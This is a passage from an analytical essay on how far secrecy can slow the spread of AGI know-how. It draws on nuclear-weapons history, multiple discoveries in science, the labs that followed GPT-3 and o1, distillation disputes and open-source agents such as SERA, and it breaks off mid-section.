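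MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified the claim heavily. Everyone would still know that the bomb was possible, which matters because governments are reluctant to spend huge sums on something that may not work. The Soviet programme became a top priority only after the United States had used the bomb, and Britain's first test encouraged France. The nuclear power industry would also preserve some of the skills. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they added that their research did not rule out a crude weapon made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. Later work on disarmament treats know-how as only part of what must be addressed. According to *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), making disarmament hard to reverse also means dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

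### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, a secret test of how far capable people could get in designing a nuclear bomb without inside help. The "Nth" country was the unknown country that might acquire the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has released much of what is known about the experiment.

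The laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon from open sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have guessed from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

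The project took about three years instead of the one its managers had expected, partly because the physicists chose the harder of two known approaches. They finished the design in late 1966 and submitted it to a hypothetical test in April 1967. They didn't learn the result until after they had briefed officials around the country, when James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

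This is the best evidence in the nuclear case that the independent-discovery barrier can be low. The published literature did not contain the secret parts of the design, but two or three beginners worked out enough of them to satisfy an expert. In the q^N model, their independent share of the unpublished pieces must have been high, at least for the pieces a design needs. Dobson said their big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. They also had two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors that nobody had in 1943.

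They were not typical beginners, though. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had help that a real developer would lack. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how they could propose an experiment in writing, and weapons designers they never met would work out the result and send it back. A country working alone would have to build the equipment, run the experiment and find out why the measurements made no sense.

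Nobody built the weapon, either. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had factories, workshops and a supply of nuclear material. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the practical problems that occupied thousands of people in the Soviet and British programmes. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was material rather than know-how, which is more than a test on paper can support. Frank himself told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

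The two bodies of evidence are compatible if design and production require different knowledge. A small, able team can work out much of a design from the literature, but production also requires skills that the literature doesn't teach. For AGI, the important question is how much of the work resembles design more than production.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, led a study of its efforts that included interviews with former members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) presents the results.

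The biological programme failed repeatedly despite the cult's money and persistence. CNAS's news summary *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the programme's leading biologist had trained in a related field and lacked the practical experience the work required. Danzig said that such work needs "a hands-on feel". The cult's structure also made it harder to learn from failures, because senior members hid them by exaggerating their progress to please the leader.

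The chemical programme succeeded. Danzig thought that people with suitable training could work from existing instructions in that field, and the cult could buy the equipment openly. Its attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

Both results fit the theory of absorptive capacity, since the cult did better where written instructions matched what its people could already do. But they count against the diagnostic reading of the independent-discovery argument, in which a developer's failure to find one piece is a sign that it will miss others. Anyone who had watched only the biological programme would have judged the cult incompetent and therefore harmless. A developer's q can be very low for one kind of piece and high for another.

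The cult also had time to make mistakes. Fox News' *Study* reports that the researchers considered persistence the key to its success. According to CNAS, the Japanese police pursued the cult laxly, but their occasional actions made it shelve its weapons programmes several times. This single case cannot show how often persistence would make up for missing know-how.

### Know-how in training AI models

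Much of the know-how in AI is about what goes wrong. In October 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and also trains some, published *The Smol Training Playbook*, a long guide based on its own experience. The guide argues that research papers make training look straightforward because they report only what worked, leaving out the late-night debugging and the sudden jumps in a model's error rate. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture about the same work, Lewis Tunstall goes further, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

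*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes several problems Hugging Face had while training SmolLM3, a small language model with three billion parameters. The model had already processed a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) when the team found that it was doing worse than expected. The cause was a subtle bug in the code that divided the model's calculations among several chips. Training had also slowed down, first because the storage system kept moving data out of reach and then because of a fault in the software that fed data to the model. These faults were unrelated to the ideas behind language models, so a developer that knew every published idea could still lose weeks to each of them.

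A paper on training data may report that a certain mixture of web pages, code and mathematics worked well, but the reader still has to decide what to change for a larger model or a different collection of text. Experienced researchers make such choices partly from memory of earlier attempts, many of which they never published.

Even so, it seems that people can write down most of this know-how when they want to. Hugging Face did so in its guide, and a team that reads it can check for the same bug on the first day. In its *SmolLM3* announcement, the company also linked to the configuration files, which give the exact proportions of each kind of data, and promised to release the logs and intermediate versions of the model.

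Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that a single researcher, using a recipe of this sort and one multi-chip computer, reproduced the main stages of post-training in a matter of weeks. Post-training is the work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The Soviet experience with Fuchs's description was very different. But the researcher was a specialist, so the result doesn't show that a novice could do the same. The work also covered only the later and cheaper part of making a model, and it reproduced a recipe, which is easier than improving on one.

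Software also avoids some of the difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. The designers in their study complained that no two batches of material were quite the same and that written specifications always left something to the worker's judgement. A copied program or set of model weights is identical to the original, as when EURISKO was revived from its old code. A developer who copies the weights can skip the training and does not need the know-how that went into it. This also makes AI harder to uninvent than the bomb, because a stored model would still run after the people who trained it had retired.

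Feedback is also usually faster. A researcher can train a small model in hours and try again the same day, whereas a weapons designer might wait months for a test. AI systems can help find bugs. But some problems appear only in large runs, and the SmolLM3 bug went unnoticed for a trillion tokens of training. The know-how for the largest models is therefore probably the hardest to replace, because people learn it from mistakes in runs that only a few companies can afford.

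### Hiring the people who know

A developer can also get tacit knowledge by hiring someone who has it. States seeking nuclear weapons rarely did this. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work, and instead sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that many of its weapons scientists would move to hostile states, but this mass move never happened. Dennis mentions one apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who reportedly helped Iran.

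AI companies often hire from each other, and the law does little to stop them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there at around the same time, and accused it of encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. She held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that xAI had also not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew that one of the eight, Xuechen Li, might have revealed anything confidential.

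Useful knowledge may still have moved despite the ruling, which shows only that a company must prove much more than a group of departures and some questions about past work. An engineer who takes a file of secret code risks a lawsuit, but one who remembers which approaches failed can usually use that experience at a new employer. A laboratory that stops publishing can therefore still lose know-how when its employees resign. Companies evidently worry about this. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* quotes lawyers as saying that companies were turning to such lawsuits as competition for engineers grew.

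More people changed companies in a related dispute, though it is less relevant to AGI. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that OpenAI stated in a November 2026 court filing that 400 people had left Apple to work for it. The case concerns consumer devices, and the figure does not show how many of the 400 knew anything about training models.

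None of these cases measures how much faster a laboratory progressed because of the people it hired. Britain's experience suggests that a few hires would leave gaps, because even its twenty-odd Los Alamos veterans had not seen everything. But an AI company that discovers a gap can try to hire someone else to fill it, while Britain could not send anyone back to Los Alamos after 1946. So missing know-how is a much lower barrier for a rich company that experienced researchers want to join than for a small developer that has to learn from papers.

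## How often separate teams reach the same discovery

Nobody can measure a developer's q for pieces of AGI that are still unknown. The closest substitute is the history of earlier discoveries. If separate teams have often made the same discovery at about the same time, another team would soon have found an idea that one team kept secret. Many developers might then have a high independent share of the pieces that are not yet public.

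### Counting simultaneous discoveries

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace did the theory of natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiples. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 of them and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901.

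Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected about 260 cases by 1961. Merton (1963) pointed out that historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all been noticing multiples for a century and a half. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

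That claim is hard to refute. Once a discovery is in print, other people stop looking for it, and nobody can tell whether they would have found it. Merton had better evidence in Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without having seen his notes, though sometimes much later. In 1781 Cavendish worked out the relation between voltage and current now called Ohm's law, and Georg Ohm did not publish it until 1827, 46 years later. People who want time to make AI safe would welcome a delay that long.

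Michaël Bikard, an innovation researcher at the business school INSEAD, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. For example, Ogburn and Thomas listed five men as independent inventors of the steamboat, but Claude de Jouffroy ran his boat in 1783 and Robert Fulton started his service in 1807, so Fulton could have heard about other people's steamboats during the 24 years in between.

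Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, replaced the hand-picked list with an automatic search. When two teams publish the same finding at about the same time, later authors tend to cite both papers in the same brackets. Bikard's software looks for pairs cited this way. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports that it found 10,927.

That is far more than 148, but scientists publish millions of papers a year, so it doesn't show that most discoveries are multiples. The true number of near misses could be much larger, because the search misses teams that gave up when a rival published first and findings that too few people cited.

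Even an accurate rate would not be enough to work out q. Suppose that 1,000 teams each make one discovery, picked at random from 1,000 possible ones. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared this to blindfolded men reaching for apples on a tree. On average, 368 of the discoveries are made by no team, 368 by exactly one, and 264 by two or more. So about 42% of the discoveries made are multiples, even though each team had only a one in a thousand chance of making any particular discovery.

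If one of these teams hid its discovery, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of the other 999 had made it too. So the idea would probably come out, but a particular rival would almost certainly not have it. People who cite multiples to show that secrecy is futile are talking about the chance that any other team makes the discovery, while the independent-discovery argument depends on the chance that a particular team does.

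### What the discoverers had in common

At least six men claimed to have independently invented the electric railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked, in a passage that Kelly quotes, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The six may never have heard of each other, but they all knew about railroads and electric motors, so their work still depended on that of earlier inventors.

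In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. In most of the multiple discoveries on these lists, two people each supplied only the last missing piece, rather than many pieces.

In the q^N model, N is usually small when everyone publishes, because each team needs only the next step and others have already published the earlier ones. A team with q = 0.5 then has an even chance of making the next discovery, so separate teams will often make the same one. If the same teams stopped publishing, each would have to find every step itself, and a team with q = 0.5 would have about one chance in a thousand of finding ten in a row. The history of open science is therefore a poor guide to how often developers would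 make the same discoveries if they all kept their work secret.

Nuclear physics in early 1939 shows how quickly a shared starting point can lead separate teams to the same discovery. In January, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms could split. By the middle of March, one group in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who was in one of the New York groups, had guessed what Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was doing and had written to suggest keeping such results out of print, but Joliot published anyway. Secrecy in New York would have delayed the discovery by a few weeks at most, but only because all three groups had started from the same Berlin paper.

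### Knowing that something is possible

American physicists did begin to withhold their papers on fission in 1940, but the absence of papers also revealed information. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped to discover that uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit by anything. During the war he was training as an aircraft engineer. According to Scientific Russia, a science news site, he came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had made the research secret. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

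The historian David Holloway tells the same story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He dates the letter to April 1942 and adds that Flerov had gone to a university library in Voronezh to see whether anyone had responded to his own discovery. Nobody had, and the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing on fission.

The letter probably did not start the Soviet programme by itself. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since autumn 1941, and Flerov had already argued for resuming the work at a seminar in Kazan and in a letter to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, according to the Nuclear Museum. But his inference was correct, and he made it without reading any secret documents.

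Flerov's knowledge of how to build a bomb came from the literature from before 1940, which his colleagues also had, and not from the silence. In February 1941, V. A. Maslov wrote in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* that a chain reaction seemed possible in uranium-235, and that most of the papers behind this conclusion came from abroad. The silence let Flerov add, a year later, that capable people in other countries evidently thought the idea worth pursuing.

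Information like that is outside help, but it is hard to count in pieces. A developer who knows that something can be done is more willing to spend money on it, keeps going after failures and wastes less effort on alternatives, which raises q for many pieces at once. In the model with twenty pieces, telling a developer with q = 0.8 one piece raises its chance of AGI from 1.2% to 1.4%. If learning that AGI is possible instead raises its q to 0.9, its chance rises to 12.2%. The increase to 0.9 is invented, but even an increase to 0.81 would help more than the piece would.

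Few people could have used Flerov's clue. He went looking for the articles because he worked on uranium himself, and a reader who knew nothing about fission would not have noticed that the articles were missing. The faintest hints are useful mainly to people who are already close to a discovery, and in the q^N model most of the danger also comes from those people.

### Who followed GPT-3

Separate AI developers have reached the same discovery several times. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies Ben Cottier completed for Rethink Priorities in 2022, traces how other developers got similar models.

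DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful outright copy, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded. During those 23 months, several other organisations made comparable models by slightly changing published methods, which Cottier calls incremental research.

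Most of the insights these developers used were public, and so were software tools for training large models. Cottier identified the main obstacles as the cost of computing and, after that, a shortage of people with the right experience. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for the original model, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on its copy, partly because it had newer chips. Meta's core team had 11 people and OpenAI's had 25. The 23 months therefore show how long a well-funded developer took to assemble the people and computers when the main ideas were already published, and are only weak evidence of how long it would have taken to find those ideas.

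DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computers. Cottier judged that they were held back because they did not realise how useful such a model would be and how predictably it would improve with size. Across all the cases, he ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped others up. Like Flerov, the strongest followers mostly needed to learn that the project was worth the effort.

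Cottier found little sign of true simultaneous discovery. He estimated that without the GPT-3 paper and an earlier one on scaling, it would have taken about six months (90% range 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the regularities behind it. This is one researcher's judgement about something that did not happen, but few others have tried to put a number on the question.

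Taken at face value, six months is a short time. If the chance of success is the same every month and six months is the median wait, there was a 75% chance that at least one other developer would have made the same discovery within a year, and a 94% chance within two. But if ten equally able developers were working independently, each would have had only about a 13% chance of making it within a year. DeepMind's chance was presumably well above that, and most other developers' far below.

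### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI had improved this reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The announcement included graphs of scores rising steadily with more training and with more time spent reasoning, and a few complete examples of the reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the training method. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

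The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. Alibaba and Google followed before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, and the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 against 79.2% for o1, and Moonshot reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5.

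The two companies used very similar methods. Both let the model write at length, checked whether the final answer was right and reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. Neither method searched through a tree of possible steps or used a second model to grade each step, though many outsiders had guessed that o1 worked in one of these ways. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it could not make either work well on a large scale. In a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied the shared method to an ordinary language model without first showing it any worked examples, and the model's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

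Bikard's software would probably class the two reports as twins. But both teams knew from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and that more of it worked better, so neither had to gamble on the basic approach. They still had to discover which of the many possible versions was the right one, which took about four months.

| Developer and model | What it published | What it worked out, by its own account | What a rival says it took |
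|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results, a general description and a few examples of reasoning | How to train reasoning on a large scale | Nothing comparable |
| DeepSeek, R1 | The trained model, the method and some failed attempts, but not the training data | That simple automatic rewards are enough; the learning algorithm | Outputs of OpenAI's models |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | The method, but not the trained model | A similar simple method for very long answers | Outputs of Claude, in a later accusation that does not name k1.5 |

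DeepSeek developed at least one of its contributions without drawing on o1. It published its learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a separate model to estimate how well the main one is doing.

Publishing the R1 method made the next round of replication much faster. Within days Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect with a small model and a simple number game for about $30. This was only a toy version of R1, but a few weeks earlier hardly anyone outside the large companies had known that such a simple recipe would work.

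A well-staffed laboratory that knows its goal and roughly which approach to take therefore seems likely to find the rest within a year or two, with a probability of perhaps 0.9 for a piece of this kind. At least four developers did so with o1. This estimate rests on a single success that everyone in the field had heard about. There is much less evidence about pieces that nobody has announced, and Cottier's six months is a guess about precisely that case. The cases are also weak evidence about ordinary developers, because those who tried and failed rarely publish that.

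### The accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When DeepSeek compared two mid-sized models of the same size, distillation worked far better than having the model learn to reason by itself. The model trained by the R1-Zero method, which learned by itself, scored 47% on the competition problems, while the one trained on examples written by R1 scored 72.6%.

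American companies say some of their rivals have been copying without permission. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek responded that September in material accompanying the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It said it had trained the underlying language model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly.

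Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it, and others have since made the R1-Zero method work. But a language model trained on thousands of well-explained answers from the web may be easier to train to reason, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much that helped.

The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

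Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

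In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some drew attention to the model's technical innovations. Two months later, US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

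OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an attempt that July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. About 15,000 suspicious users had been involved by the time OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core part of the activity, but it was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no technical evidence for this claim and declined to say more, citing security reasons.

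The accusers have an interest in how people read these events. Anthropic supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories made those limits look useless but depended "in significant part" on American models, without saying how large a part. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the government's disclosures nor Anthropic's measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges doesn't show this either, so somebody would have to train the same model with and without the copied outputs and compare the results, as DeepSeek did with its own.

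If the accusations are correct, they lower the estimate of these companies' independent shares, but not to zero. A company can distil another's model to save money on something it could have done itself, or because it doesn't know how the original works. In the second case, the company gets a model that performs well on many tasks but doesn't learn how to make the next advance. The original model's owner would see the same logs in both cases.

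The borrowing goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model and measures how long Chinese models take to reach each level that an American model reached first. In January 2026 it reported an average delay of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. Mozilla has reported that Chinese open-weight models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

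Newer figures mostly compare models' scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-run newspaper.

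Converting a gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast the leaders are improving. The gap also tends to shrink as the best models approach full marks, whether or not the followers are catching up on harder work. Release dates are an imperfect guide too, because a team can delay publication by longer than the lag between teams, so the public order of events can differ from the real one. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine.

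Suppose, though, that the lag really is about six months. The follower might make all its own discoveries but arrive half a year late because it has fewer chips. Or it might wait for each new model, study whatever the leader has revealed, copy some outputs and hire a few people who know the rest. An outsider couldn't tell which was happening as long as the leader kept advancing. If the leader stopped, a follower that made its own discoveries would overtake it in about six months and keep going, while one that depended on the leader would catch up and then slow down sharply.

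tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people who want American companies to slow down for safety should care about this and not about the current lag. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return home and help from American models in doing the work. They consider distillation especially important because it may contribute a lot and would be comparatively easy to stop.

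The crackdown on distillation may provide some evidence of how much the followers relied on copying. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months, partly because of the crackdown. If the lag does grow, the followers probably depended on copying more than they admitted. But Ahmed also named export controls and the state of China's own chips as causes, and a shortage of computing power would set back even a developer that had never copied anything.

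A follower that reaches a result first is better evidence of independence, because it has no leader to copy. Every model that set a new record on Epoch's combined score between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, but followers have come first on narrower measures. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself, before the June 2026 comparison. Distillation could still have helped, because a developer can copy from several models and then train further. But Zhipu must have added something that none of those models had, as DeepSeek did with GRPO.

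## Assembling AGI from parts that others made

People routinely use technology that they could not have invented and don't understand. A programmer can add a map to a phone app without knowing how to launch a satellite. A developer might likewise download a model, training software and a program that lets the model operate a computer, and combine them into a system that the developer's own staff could not have designed. The q^N model excludes this possibility because it assumes that a developer must discover or learn every piece of AGI.

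Suppose that AGI needs twenty pieces and that a model anyone can download contains fifteen of them. A developer with a 50% chance of finding each piece (q = 0.5) then has to find only five, so its chance of building AGI is about 3% instead of one in a million.

The parts need not be dangerous by themselves. Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the AI safety group Orthogonal, argues that even controllable "tool AI can be used to assist in building non-tool AI". Leake would therefore like people who work on safety to have easier access to such tools than everyone else, which is impossible once a tool is free to download.

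People have long disagreed about whether something can be built this way without a theory of it. In the thread under *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, one reader mocked AI without theory by comparing it to designing aircraft by trial and error, with wings that flap and perhaps some feathers. Another answered that this approach had produced aeroplanes before anyone could design them from pure theory. The reply is fair, although the Wright brothers also measured wing shapes carefully in a wind tunnel, so they did know something about their parts.

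### Which parts exist

The largest part is an open-weight model. One example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026). Moonshot had to choose a design, collect and filter the training text, and keep thousands of chips working together, but a developer who downloads the model can skip this work.

Training recipes are also available. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code as well as its models. The laboratory later ran the reinforcement learning stage for longer on the same data, and the model gained at least 4 points on a mathematics competition and 20 points on a test of following instructions. Anyone with the recipe and enough chips could have made that improvement without a new idea.

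Free software libraries train and run the models. Agent software, often called a scaffold, lets a model read and edit files and run commands, then gives it the results so it can choose its next step.

Small systems made from such parts can already match slightly older commercial ones at some jobs. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model, with OpenAI's GPT-5, then about nine months old, on thirty tasks that involve using software tools. Both succeeded about 60% of the time, but Gemma, run on a desktop computer, cost about a fifteenth as much per completed task.

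A developer still has to choose parts that suit each other, connect them, and supply any ability that none of them has.

### Invention as recombination

Some economists think all invention works roughly like this. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, and compared the process to crossing plants at an agricultural station to breed better varieties. W. Brian Arthur, in *The Nature of Technology*, argued that inventors solve problems by combining existing pieces, and that the results become pieces for later inventions.

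The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast:

| Parts available | Possible pairs | Possible combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

Each new part roughly doubles the last column. Nearly all the combinations are useless, because the parts do the same job, don't fit together, or fit together but do nothing anyone wants. A team that could test a thousand combinations a day would need about three years to try every combination of twenty parts, and about three million years for forty. Weitzman concluded that growth is limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn so many possible ideas into something usable.

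Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that steady growth is possible even if very good combinations are extremely rare. In the simplest version, doubling the number of combinations tested improves the best one found by a fixed amount. Each new part doubles the number of possible combinations, so it improves the best one by about the same amount. New parts only help a developer who can test the combinations they add. A developer who can test only a thousand at random does about as well with ten parts as with forty.

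Experts choose parts deliberately. According to Pacific Standard's *Where Does Innovation Come From?*, Arthur thinks invention depends on what he calls deep craft, meaning "a superb command of the pieces in a toolbox". Deep craft sounds much like absorptive capacity, and Arthur's view counts against the idea that a developer could assemble AGI without understanding any of the parts.

But a developer doesn't need deep craft to find a combination that is already known. Anyone can read that a language model, a set of worked examples and a scaffold together make a useful agent. Recombination theory therefore supports the assembly objection most strongly once somebody has built AGI and described how its parts fit together. Until then, a developer still has to discover the right combination.

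### A coding agent for a few thousand dollars

In January 2026 the Allen Institute released SERA, a coding agent that repairs and improves software by itself. One researcher, two engineers and two advisers made it (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, *SERA*, 2026). They started with 32 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, when larger laboratories were using hundreds.

Others made most of the parts the team used. The team started from Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it on examples generated by GLM-4.6, a larger open-weight model from Zhipu AI. A free scaffold called SWE-agent connected the models to the code they were working on. That code came from 121 public projects that another group had prepared.

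To produce an example, the team pointed GLM at a randomly chosen function in a program and told it there was a bug nearby. Often there was no bug, and GLM tidied the code, added a missing check or corrected the documentation. It then wrote up its change in the style of a bug report. GLM then started again from the original program and, guided only by this report, tried to make the same change. The team trained Qwen on about 25,000 records of these second attempts.

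Earlier projects had run tests to make sure that every example was correct. Shen and colleagues, who made SERA, couldn't afford the equipment for this, so they checked how many lines the two changes had in common. They then found that examples that failed this check were just as good for training. Their guess is that a wrong attempt can still demonstrate useful skills. They used a method that worked, though they didn't know exactly why it did, and according to the assembly objection a developer can do the same.

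They measured the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that people had reported in popular Python programs. A system solves a problem if the program then passes its tests. These scores all use the same limit on how much text a model can consider at once:

| System | Part it plays | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | Base model | 24.4% |
| DeepSWE | Earlier agent with the same base | 42.2% |
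| SERA-32B | Finished agent | 49.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | Source of the training examples | 60.8% |

The headline cost of generating the data and training the model was $2,000, or 40 days' use of one GPU, but that is the cost of beating earlier fully open agents, such as DeepSWE. Shen and colleagues estimate that matching Devstral Small 2, which solved 50% of the problems, costs about $9,000. The version of SERA that solved 49.5% therefore probably cost closer to $9,000 than $2,000. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the cost of making Qwen and GLM.

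### Where SERA's ability came from

By simple subtraction, Qwen supplied 24.4 of the 49.5 percentage points, or about half. This understates its contribution, because the training could only work on a model that already knew a lot about programming. When the team applied the same method to a Qwen model a quarter the size, the trained model solved only 31.7% of the problems.

Much of the other half came from GLM. In a separate experiment with a smaller GLM model, the team trained Qwen on 4,200 examples, and it scored 41%. When the team removed the written reasoning from those examples and left only the actions, Qwen scored 23%, slightly below its score before this training. Qwen had evidently been learning from GLM's written reasoning.

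About 3,000 examples from the smaller GLM model were enough to bring Qwen to roughly 41%, and the full 25,000 from GLM-4.6 added only about nine points. This suggests that the training mostly taught Qwen to apply knowledge it already had.

The team did discover a much cheaper way to produce the examples. It estimated that an earlier project using reinforcement learning had spent 26 times as much to reach the same performance. But two downloaded models supplied nearly everything else. If each method inside those models counts as a piece, the team independently discovered only a tiny share of the pieces in SERA, yet it still built a strong agent.

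### Joining the parts is skilled work

Tim Dettmers (2026), one of the two advisers, gives a longer account than the paper does. He was already well known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware when he switched to coding agents in August 2024. He first used an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, which solved essentially none of the SWE-bench problems. It kept miscopying function names, so its commands failed and it tried something else.

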